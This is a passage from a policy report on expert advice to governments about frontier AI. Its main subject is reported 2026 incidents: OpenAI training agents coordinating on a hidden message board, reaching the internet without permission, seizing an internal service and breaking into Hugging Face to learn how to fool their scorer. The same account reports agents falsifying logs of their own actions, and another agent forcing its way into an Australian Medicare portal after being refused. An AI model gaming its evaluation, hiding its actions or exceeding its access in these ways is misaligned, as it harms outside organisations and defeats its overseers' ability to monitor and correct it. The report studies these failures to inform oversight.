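| By 26 May | Agents in training are leaving each other messages, and some have reached the internet without permission. An internal team notices both |
| 27 June | A security alarm goes off. On-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service. They shut it down and add protections |
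| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and get onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI's investigators to their own agents, and they inform Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

Staff therefore had three warnings in under six weeks, while outsiders had none. OpenAI concedes that it could have acted sooner on some of these signals. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. If a minister had asked those leaders on 7 July whether the tests were safe, they would probably have given a sincere but wrong answer. The on-call staff could have given the minister better facts, but on 27 June they had themselves chosen to let the test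 continue.

Hugging Face's own security team caught the attack on its systems. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, to examine how the agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to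 OpenAI's models.

The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This corrected OpenAI's (2026) statement of 21 July that the models broke in to get solutions to the test. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had earned the answers honestly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check.

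The difference matters for designing safeguards. If agents are only trying to get the answers, a company can hide the answers better. But these agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, which both staff and investigators depend on. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries, although the ones the investigators found were small and easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people.

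OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the investigation would not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry or the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training. The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private version.

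They also had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the average was two million tokens, at about three-quarters of a word each, the total was:

1,300 × 2,000,000 × 0.75 ≈ 2 billion words

Three people who each read 120,000 words a day would need more than 20 years to read the transcripts. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. They saw no sign that it had misled them on purpose, but they could not rule it out. A panel of lawyers with the same transcripts would have been in a much worse position, so this kind of outside scrutiny seems to require practitioners.

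A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that American air-crash investigators have. METR also wants more access and, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, proposes that outsiders trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and judge whether the planned fixes would work, which could take months.

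### The Medicare portal

In a smaller case, on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files through an Australian government website without the site's operators noticing. The website publishes statistics from the Medicare health insurance scheme, and the agent was researching public spending on medicine. It found a way in after the site refused some of its requests. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

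According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, during the review it began after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. The delay was therefore:

54 days to discover it + 30 days to report it = 84 days

OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. It may have needed some of those 30 days to establish what the agent had done in Australia, but it published its long report on Hugging Face midway through them. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that Albanese wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

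Hugging Face could have warned the public even if OpenAI had stayed silent, but Australia apparently knew nothing until the email arrived. A government in that position depends entirely on the developer's staff, and the developer decides when its staff may speak.

### Rules that age

Laws written without operational knowledge can go out of date quickly. Legislators wanted a measure of a model's power that a company could calculate in advance, and they chose training compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training. California's frontier AI law of 2025 kept the 10^26 operations of the 2023 executive order, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" above 10^25. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and by the number of tokens in the training data. For a model with 500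 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, that gives:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

This model would fall just below the American threshold and well above the European one.

Compute was a reasonable proxy while companies improved their models mainly by making them bigger. Then they learned to get more out of a given model by training it to reason. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. A threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the more capable model. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again, so the threshold may still cover most of the models that matter.

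The Hugging Face attack shows a different weakness in thresholds. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model that drove the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet METR attributes about 95 per cent of the agents involved to the research model. How OpenAI had trained it probably mattered more than its size. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers can, and a threshold for training compute does not cover anything that happens after training.

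Legislators foresaw some of this. The European Commission can change its threshold or add a model to the list on other grounds, and California's law requires a yearly review of its definitions. Many technical researchers, not only civilians, had supported the measure. Engineers who were developing reasoning models in 2023 had a better chance of seeing the problem coming, but their work was a trade secret.

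A related mistake is to require tests that nobody has invented. In *Technical Research and Talent Is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024), Reuel, Soder and colleagues compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the technical tools then available and found large gaps. For example, the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to use "standardised protocols" for evaluation, but hardly any existed at the time.

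Many more tests now exist. Virologists have written one on laboratory problems, several governments run institutes that test models, and a European code of practice explains how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements. The tests can still be faulty. Some ExploitGym problems had no solution, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were mostly those stuck on impossible problems. A law can now require a cybersecurity test, but someone who has run one still needs to say whether the test works.

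### Pay and silence

The first argument against relying on the developers' staff is financial, since most of them own shares in their company or expect to. Suppose an engineer holds shares worth $3 million, and delaying a model by six months would cut the company's value by 10 per cent. The delay would cost her $300,000. A think-tank analyst can recommend it without losing any money, but also loses nothing if it turns out to be a mistake.

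Owning shares gives staff a reason to fear a disaster that would ruin the company, but less reason to fear harms that would fall on other people or come after they have sold their shares.

Companies have also used shares to keep people quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of *AI 2027*, refused, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the condition and said it would not take back anyone's shares.

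California's 2025 law protects employees who warn the authorities of a catastrophic risk, but mainly those whose job is to manage such risks. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming has less protection. Confidentiality also restricts people who own no shares. OpenAI, for example, removed from METR's report some details of how it had trained and used the research model, saying they were intellectual property.

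### Three kinds of capture

Capture occurs when private interests bend public decisions in their favour. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, argues that AI regulators are especially exposed to capture because almost everyone who understands the most advanced models works for the companies being regulated. The brief distinguishes three kinds of capture.

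Materialist capture works through money and careers, such as campaign donations or the prospect of a job in the industry. The evidence on careers is mixed. Some of the research von Knebel cites found that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which would encourage officials to be competent and strict. Other research found that commissioners who later joined the industry became friendlier to it in their last year in office.

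Cultural capture can happen without bribery, when officials come to see the industry's people as colleagues, defer to their status, or feel loyal to them. Independent practitioners can feel similar pressure, and METR was unusually open about it. Its investigators wrote that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. Readers can't tell how much the worry changed the report, but they would not have known about it if METR hadn't disclosed it.

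Information capture happens when a regulator sees only the evidence a company selects, or receives so much evidence that it cannot find the important parts. This can happen without bad intentions. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. From these, the investigators thought that a word the agents kept using named a stage in a project. They learned only on the third visit, with a much larger set, that it named the agent organising much of the work.

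The EU's expert group on AI guidelines had only four ethicists among its 52 members, and von Knebel reports that the group dropped proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. He also cites Boeing, whose engineers knew the aircraft best but whose staff certified much of their own work before the two crashes of the 737 MAX. He still thinks regulators must learn from industry, provided they build enough knowledge of their own to question what they hear.

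### Too much deference to technologists

In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, Mittelsteadt (2023) complained that American officials automatically turned to technologists. He counted only four people with non-technical backgrounds among the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee. The rest were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. On the National Security Commission on AI, he wrote, every commissioner was a computer scientist, a Silicon Valley insider or an official from a technical agency.

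Mittelsteadt's best example is a task force that Congress set up to plan shared computing facilities for AI researchers. The problem was partly economic, since the facilities were meant to help people who could not afford to compete with the big companies, yet Congress required all 12 members to be technical experts. Their 104-page report described the proposed service in detail but included only two paragraphs on the problem it was meant to solve. Mittelsteadt thought the cost of computing was seldom a serious barrier. That is debatable, especially for academics who want to study the largest models, but the task force should have examined the question.

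The committee counts are weaker evidence than they seem. An executive or a professor of computer science may never have trained, tested or secured a frontier model, and many of the 22 would therefore count as civilian analysts in this report. Officials had deferred to technical credentials, which are easy to check, but may still have had few advisers with hands-on knowledge. Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist himself, agrees that the government needs more technical staff, but he objects to giving them the top posts and leaving out people who understand labour markets, copyright or hospitals.

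### When the experts lose control of the test

The practitioners' record in 2026 also counts against trusting them in their own area of expertise. Hugging Face was one of several victims of badly contained tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had misconfigured, some as far back as April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). A harmful software package made by one of the models ran on 15 systems. Axios reported that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

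These companies employ some of the best security engineers in the world, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain why testers miss containment failures. Testers see at once whether an agent has solved a problem, but they won't see where else it has been unless they look. Bomber Command's crews had the same difficulty in 1941, when they could not see where their bombs fell. Testers can therefore run hundreds of tests without learning that agents can get out of the test environment.

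In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN Scientific Panel on AI says the immediate lesson of the Hugging Face attack was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do, because stronger security might not contain an agent that can plan around it. If the panel is right about the basic practices, a bank's security chief who had never worked on a frontier model could have asked useful questions, such as why OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service.

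### Who pays the civilians?

Civilian analysts have interests too. For years Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk outside the companies. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave $55 million to start Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which advises the American government on AI. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through an institute called Horizon. Politico also reported that it had given more than $15 million that year to RAND, which had helped with the executive order on AI.

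None of this shows that the donor told anyone what to say. But a foundation that considers AI very dangerous will tend to fund people who already agree, much as the organisers of Team B chose people who already distrusted the Soviet Union. The people it funds can all be honest and still give a government a slanted picture. If a minister hears the same warning from five institutes with the same donor, those are not five independent opinions.

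The UN's scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity, faces similar questions. In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues noted in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its* that the panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not disclosed how much each gave or on what conditions. Nor had it published any declarations of its members' interests. They added that this was "not evidence of capture". CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* traces part of the problem to the panel's founding document, which left open how its rules of procedure would be set. At the UN's climate panel, a plenary of member governments decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

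On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies it had assessed. The UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest, according to the headline.

A conflict of interest gives someone a reason to be biased but doesn't show that they were. Four days before Ahmed's article, the panel had published a harsh judgment of OpenAI's safeguards, which is hard to explain as a favour to the company's funders. But some people who invest in AI companies also pay for research into the dangers of AI, so it isn't clear which way their influence would push. Joëlle Barral, listed in the UN's *Panel Members*, has a plainer interest because she leads research at Google DeepMind. She also brings knowledge from inside a frontier developer,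 and the panel should disclose what she and the other members might gain or lose.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, thinks the warnings are motivated by self-interest. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In September 2026, Hallas reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks had suggested the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned of human extinction, was "orchestrated".

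The economics behind the charge are sound. Suppose that complying with a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 40 per cent for a start-up that takes in $50 million, and the start-up may give up. An established company could therefore welcome a law that costs it money. In May 2023 Altman proposed to the Senate that powerful models be licensed, and Mittelsteadt describes how quickly the proposal spread to a bill in Pennsylvania.

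But the incumbents don't agree on regulation. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were backing a political campaign of more than $100 million against strict AI regulation. Some rules also fall hardest on the largest companies. California reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so those duties seem unlikely to protect them from start-ups. Sacks also invests in technology companies, so his test applies to him too.

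The charge applies less well to individual staff than to companies. NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested, so he gave up any claim to them. That makes it less likely that he was taking part in a publicity campaign. Kokotajlo risked most of what he owned. Euronews (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma left his job as a safety researcher at Anthropic in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril" from AI and other crises. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI at about the same time with "deep reservations" about the company's strategy, so not every resignation is a warning of catastrophe.

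When people make sacrifices to give a warning, that is good evidence that they mean it but much weaker evidence that they are right. Those who leave are likely to be among the most worried. Colleagues who stay may have seen the same things and been less alarmed, or they may have more shares to lose. Coxon said that the people who build AI think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. This is partly a claim about what his colleagues think, and an anonymous staff survey could check that part. Whether they are right about the danger is one of Weinberg's trans-scientific questions, which experience in training models does not qualify anyone to answer.

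The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reports UN panel members' replies to such statements. Barral said "investing in fear is not that helpful". As a Google DeepMind executive, she has an obvious interest in saying so, particularly since an engineer who left her company in July had given a similar warning. But the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, who takes the danger very seriously, also asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate.

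Departing staff are most useful when they describe events. If someone had resigned from OpenAI at the end of June 2026, they could have told a regulator about the alarm on June 27 and the decision to let the test continue. The regulator could then have asked to see the records of both more than a week before the attack on Hugging Face.

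## What forms does advice to governments take?

Governments have set up bodies to advise them on frontier AI because staff who resign are a haphazard source of warnings. By late 2026 their sources of advice included institutes that test models, a scientific panel with a role in European law, two international assessments of the evidence, a task force of senior American officials, and councils of scientists, business people and former officials.

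Advisory bodies differ in who sits on them, what their members may see, whether anyone must respond to those members, who can dismiss them, and how long the body lasts. All five mattered in nuclear history. RAND's analysts could work out where to base bombers because the Air Force opened its depots to them and let them spend nearly three years on the problem. Peurifoy waited about 16 years for action on unsafe weapons, partly because nobody had to answer him. JASON could have closed in 2019, when the Pentagon cancelled the competition for its contract.

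### Britain's testing institute

Governments can get practitioners' knowledge most directly by employing them. Britain has done so since 2023 through what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has more than a hundred technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the institute tests the most powerful models before release. No British law requires companies to allow this, so the institute depends on their continued agreement.

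The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some of its results. For example, it found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A minister who wants to restrict the hacking skills of closed models can infer that the restriction would probably delay public access to those skills by about half a year.

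In 2025 the institute's job adverts offered technical staff up to about £145,000 a year, which is very high for the British civil service but far below what frontier companies pay senior researchers. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, describes other obstacles in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Rigid promotion structures frustrate staff, and recruiters who hide candidates' names and use standardised panels can miss specialists in very small fields. Security clearance is slow and can exclude experts who have not lived in Britain long. As a result, officials may discuss who might use a model in an attack without a tester present who knows how the model fails.

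The institute has found ways around some of these obstacles, including a faster hiring route. Wallich and a colleague also developed training on frontier AI that has reached more than 400 civil servants. The training should help officials ask better questions about a test result, though a few days of it won't give them anything like Collins's fluency in gravitational-wave physics.

In July 2026 the Cabinet Office (2026), in *AI to power change at the heart of government*, announced a new AI Taskforce and said that responsibility for AISI would move into the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Patrick Vallance, who was the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Vallance has long experience of explaining science to ministers, though he has never built AI models.

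The Taskforce's main job, though, is to speed up the use of AI in public services and the economy. A tester who found a serious flaw in a model that departments were about to adopt would report it to officials with good reason to hope the flaw was minor, although the news would reach the prime minister quickly.

Until the end of September, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so Burnham could hear about test results from someone who ran the testing. Because this arrangement depended on one person holding two jobs, it could end without anyone deciding to end it. Leung gave up both full-time posts because of personal circumstances, and became the institute's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) promised a new prime ministerial adviser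 "in due course".

The government depends on the developers for more than access. AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits for Britain's new work on AI and biosecurity, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. That is more than the £165 million the government announced for the AI biosecurity laboratory, biological surveillance and medical countermeasures combined, although the companies set the prices of their own credits.

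AISI's testers know how a finished model behaves but usually know much less about how the company trained it or uses it internally. Wallich adds that some risks appear only once companies and government agencies are using a model, so evaluations lag behind deployment.

### The American centre

The American counterpart belongs to the Commerce Department. It used to be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Suppose that each technical employee costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads:

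$10,000,000 / $250,000 = 40 people

That would leave nothing for computing. In October the British government promised AISI an extra £120 million, which is more than CAISSI would get in ten years at its current rate.

In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since then. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

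Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so their account is less certain than the budget. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think a centre closer to the president might get more attention and perhaps more money.

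Britain has also moved its testers closer to the head of government, but it announced the move, and AISI still publishes research. Closeness alone is therefore probably not the problem. CAISI's staff may be testing models and keeping the White House well informed, but Congress, the states and independent researchers can't tell.

Testing AI agents involves problems that more money would not solve. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher about to join the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. Older tests checked whether the agent ended up booking the right flight. An agent could pass despite a serious mistake along the way, such as emailing the traveller's passport to the wrong airline, so testers need to examine every step. This takes much more skilled work than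 checking the final result.

### A panel with a power in law

The European Union's AI Act gives outside scientists a formal role in enforcement. Its Scientific Panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. According to The Brussels Times, the panel has 60 members who serve two-year terms, with experience in areas such as frontier AI, technical auditing, industry and AI's effects on society. The Act requires them to be independent of companies that provide AI. A separate Advisory Forum includes people from industry, universities and civil society.

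The panel's most unusual power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at the level of the whole Union, or meets the conditions for "systemic risk" that bring stricter duties. The alert must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model itself and, if necessary, tell the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. The Commission doesn't have to do any of this, but it would find it very hard to justify ignoring a reasoned alert if the harm then occurred.

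The panel cannot inspect a company's logs itself. It can ask the Commission to request information from the company, but it first has to know what to ask about. OpenAI's staff knew in May 2026 that agents were leaving each other messages, but no outside panel could have raised an alert about that until somebody told it.

The European Commission appointed the members of its AI Act scientific panel in June 2026. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes a special meeting with Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on 9 October and a regular meeting on 23 November, the panel's first in person. Between the two meetings, panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what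 the companies had changed as a result.

Any think tank could have written those questions, but the companies would have been free to ignore them. Under the AI Act, a developer that gives incomplete or misleading information in reply to such a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The questions came after the incidents had become public, so they do not show that the panel can spot danger early. The Commission's November account mentions no qualified alert.

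The independence rule excludes people with the most recent hands-on knowledge. An engineer who left a frontier company in 2025 could join, but by the time a two-year term ended in 2028, their experience would be about three years old. The Commission can partly make up for this by passing on what the companies tell it.

### Assessing the evidence without recommending policy

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Advisers nominated by governments and international organisations commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say. The report covers only general-purpose AI and concentrates on its risks. AISI, which is part of the British government, provides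 the secretariat, so the government could make the work much harder without dismissing anyone.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers many more subjects, including education, agriculture and culture. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Minkara gives their term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The General Assembly appointed them, so a single government that disliked a finding would struggle to remove any of them.

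CFR notes that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. The EU's rule would exclude them from its own panel. They bring knowledge that few academics have, but critics already question how the 40-member panel handles conflicts of interest.

The United States opposed the panel. An American representative quoted by the Inquirer said her country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" and complained that the selection had not been transparent. The first objection is weak because the panel has no authority over anyone. The second is stronger because UN bodies screened the candidates, and CFR describes such bodies competing with one another for mandates and money.

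The United Nations' *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's founding resolution, tasks the panel with synthesising existing research in one annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Nobody has to act on the report's findings. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*, the panel presents the report to governments at a yearly Global Dialogue and updates them up to twice a year to hear their views.

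The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first output, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven subjects, and its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

A panel that synthesises existing research has no special access to unreleased models, and its evidence can be old. Hong's trial with 153 beginners, for example, lasted about two months, and the results appeared six months after it ended. A paper published at a random point in the year then waits another six months, on average, for the next annual report:

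2 + 6 + 6 = 14 months

Governments would therefore read about a typical trial of this kind 14 months after it began, or later counting drafting time. The panel can publish shorter briefs in between, and it commented on the Hugging Face attack about two months after the attack became public. CFR points out that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny.

Requiring consensus also slows advice down. Maria Ressa, the journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, said the panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This requirement makes the report hard to dismiss, but it excludes findings that only a few testers have seen and cannot yet explain. The United Nations calls the panel an "early-warning system", but an annual report written by consensus is poorly suited to that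 role.

There are good reasons not to recommend policy. Weinberg wanted scientists to say where the science stops, which is harder for a panel that is also campaigning for a treaty. Governments that disagree about regulation can still use the same assessment. But a minister who learns from it that safeguards are falling behind still has to decide whether to license models, pay for a testing institute or wait for other countries to act.

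Large governments have staff who can decide what to do based on an assessment that makes no recommendations, but most others don't. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* reports the panel's finding that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. The countries that most need an outside assessment may therefore have the most trouble using one without recommendations. The panel does make some recommendations, however, as The National reports that it urged governments to cooperate more closely and invest in technical expertise.

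Unlike the UN's AI panel, its climate panel has member governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary, and a full cycle takes six to seven years. According to CFR, developing countries wanted governments to have more say over the AI panel too, but richer countries refused. As a result, the AI panel can work much faster, but governments may find its report easier to ignore because they had no part in approving it.

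### A task force of officials

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its leaders: Clayton; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the vice-president and the defence secretary are members, and that David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

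None of the four leaders has built or tested frontier models for a living, so all of them count as civilians here. They do have other useful expertise. Clayton can find out which foreign governments are trying to steal model weights, Ferguson knows how to investigate a company, Michael should know what the armed forces want from AI, and Kupor controls hiring rules that affect whether the government can recruit testers. But the leadership lacks anyone who can judge from experience whether a company's test was any good.

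The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but its members run agencies that do. According to CNA, Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. An outside panel depends on someone with such powers reading its report.

At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force set up three committees: Michael's on reporting and response, Kupor's on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's on law enforcement and responsibility. It also plans to create a way for developers to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. Its charter reportedly raises the question of whether the law should require such warnings, but NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* says that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

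The task force is also responsible for carrying out the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed in September. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* says the companies' promises include internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each board of directors. In an interview covered in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor said he wants the government to be able to check the results itself instead of relying on the companies' own reports. CAISSI, which has $10 million a year and no permanent director, is the obvious body to do the checking.

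The force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study the risks, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Sacks, who sits on the council, will lead the study, according to CNA. He has accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win favourable regulation, and he invests in technology companies. He could still produce a good study, especially if the council hears from testers and publishes its evidence. But readers will want to see how it treats findings that contradict his stated views.

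The force had apparently delivered no findings by early November 2026. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the White House described the council's study as commissioned. The force has 120 days to report to Trump, so its own report would be due around 12 February 2027 if the period began with the first meeting. The White House set up the force for the same 120 days, so it may disband just as others start asking questions about its report.

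Two Democrats in Congress, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, criticised the force for lacking a lasting strategy with congressional backing and suggested that it might turn out to be a public relations exercise. Their worries are reasonable, since one president can abolish the force. But it first met 11 days after Trump announced it, while the EU's panel first met in person more than two years after the AI Act became law.

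### Mixed councils

California is preparing its own rules, and on 23 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom named four people to advise on an executive order about AI. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) lists them as Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter; Gillian Hadfield, a professor who studies how to make AI act as people intend; Alondra Nelson, who once ran the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISSI).

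The group will help with proposals to place independent verifiers inside frontier companies and to require an emergency shutoff for models. Its members know a good deal about law, government and oversight, which matter most in deciding who appoints a verifier and what happens when a company objects. The group seems to lack anyone who has trained or secured a frontier model. Goldman said one of the hard questions is whether a model can be reliably shut down. To answer it, the state will need engineers who know where copies of a model run and whether an agent could start another copy elsewhere. California already regulates frontier developers, so it could put good advice into law fairly quickly.

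Canada's council has 13 members and a wider remit. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists safety, AI adoption, "national champions" and infrastructure among the council's subjects. Its members include Bengio; Hadfield; Sanja Fidler, who leads AI research at the chipmaker Nvidia; Michelle Zatlyn, who co-founded the internet security company Cloudflare; and Jody Thomas, a former national security adviser. The council combines more kinds of knowledge than any other described here, but no member comes from a team that currently tests or secures models at a leading developer. Karadeglija (2026), in *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'*, notes that the industry ministry has a separate council for more technical advice, and that others cover labour and culture.

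The government calls the council's advice independent, but a spokesperson told Karadeglija that Carney would "play an active role" in setting its agenda. Western Standard's *Carney names former adviser, Liberal strategist to AI council* points out that one member, Thomas Pitfield, used to be Carney's principal secretary, and that Carney had appointed another, Patrick Pichette, the month before to run a government digital agency. A third, Jordan Jacobs, co-founded an investment firm that invested early in Cohere, a Canadian AI developer that could benefit from a policy of national champions.

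Carney's involvement means the council will probably be heard. It may also make members reluctant to criticise his plans, which include raising AI adoption from about 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034. Ministers remain responsible for decisions and don't have to follow the council's advice.

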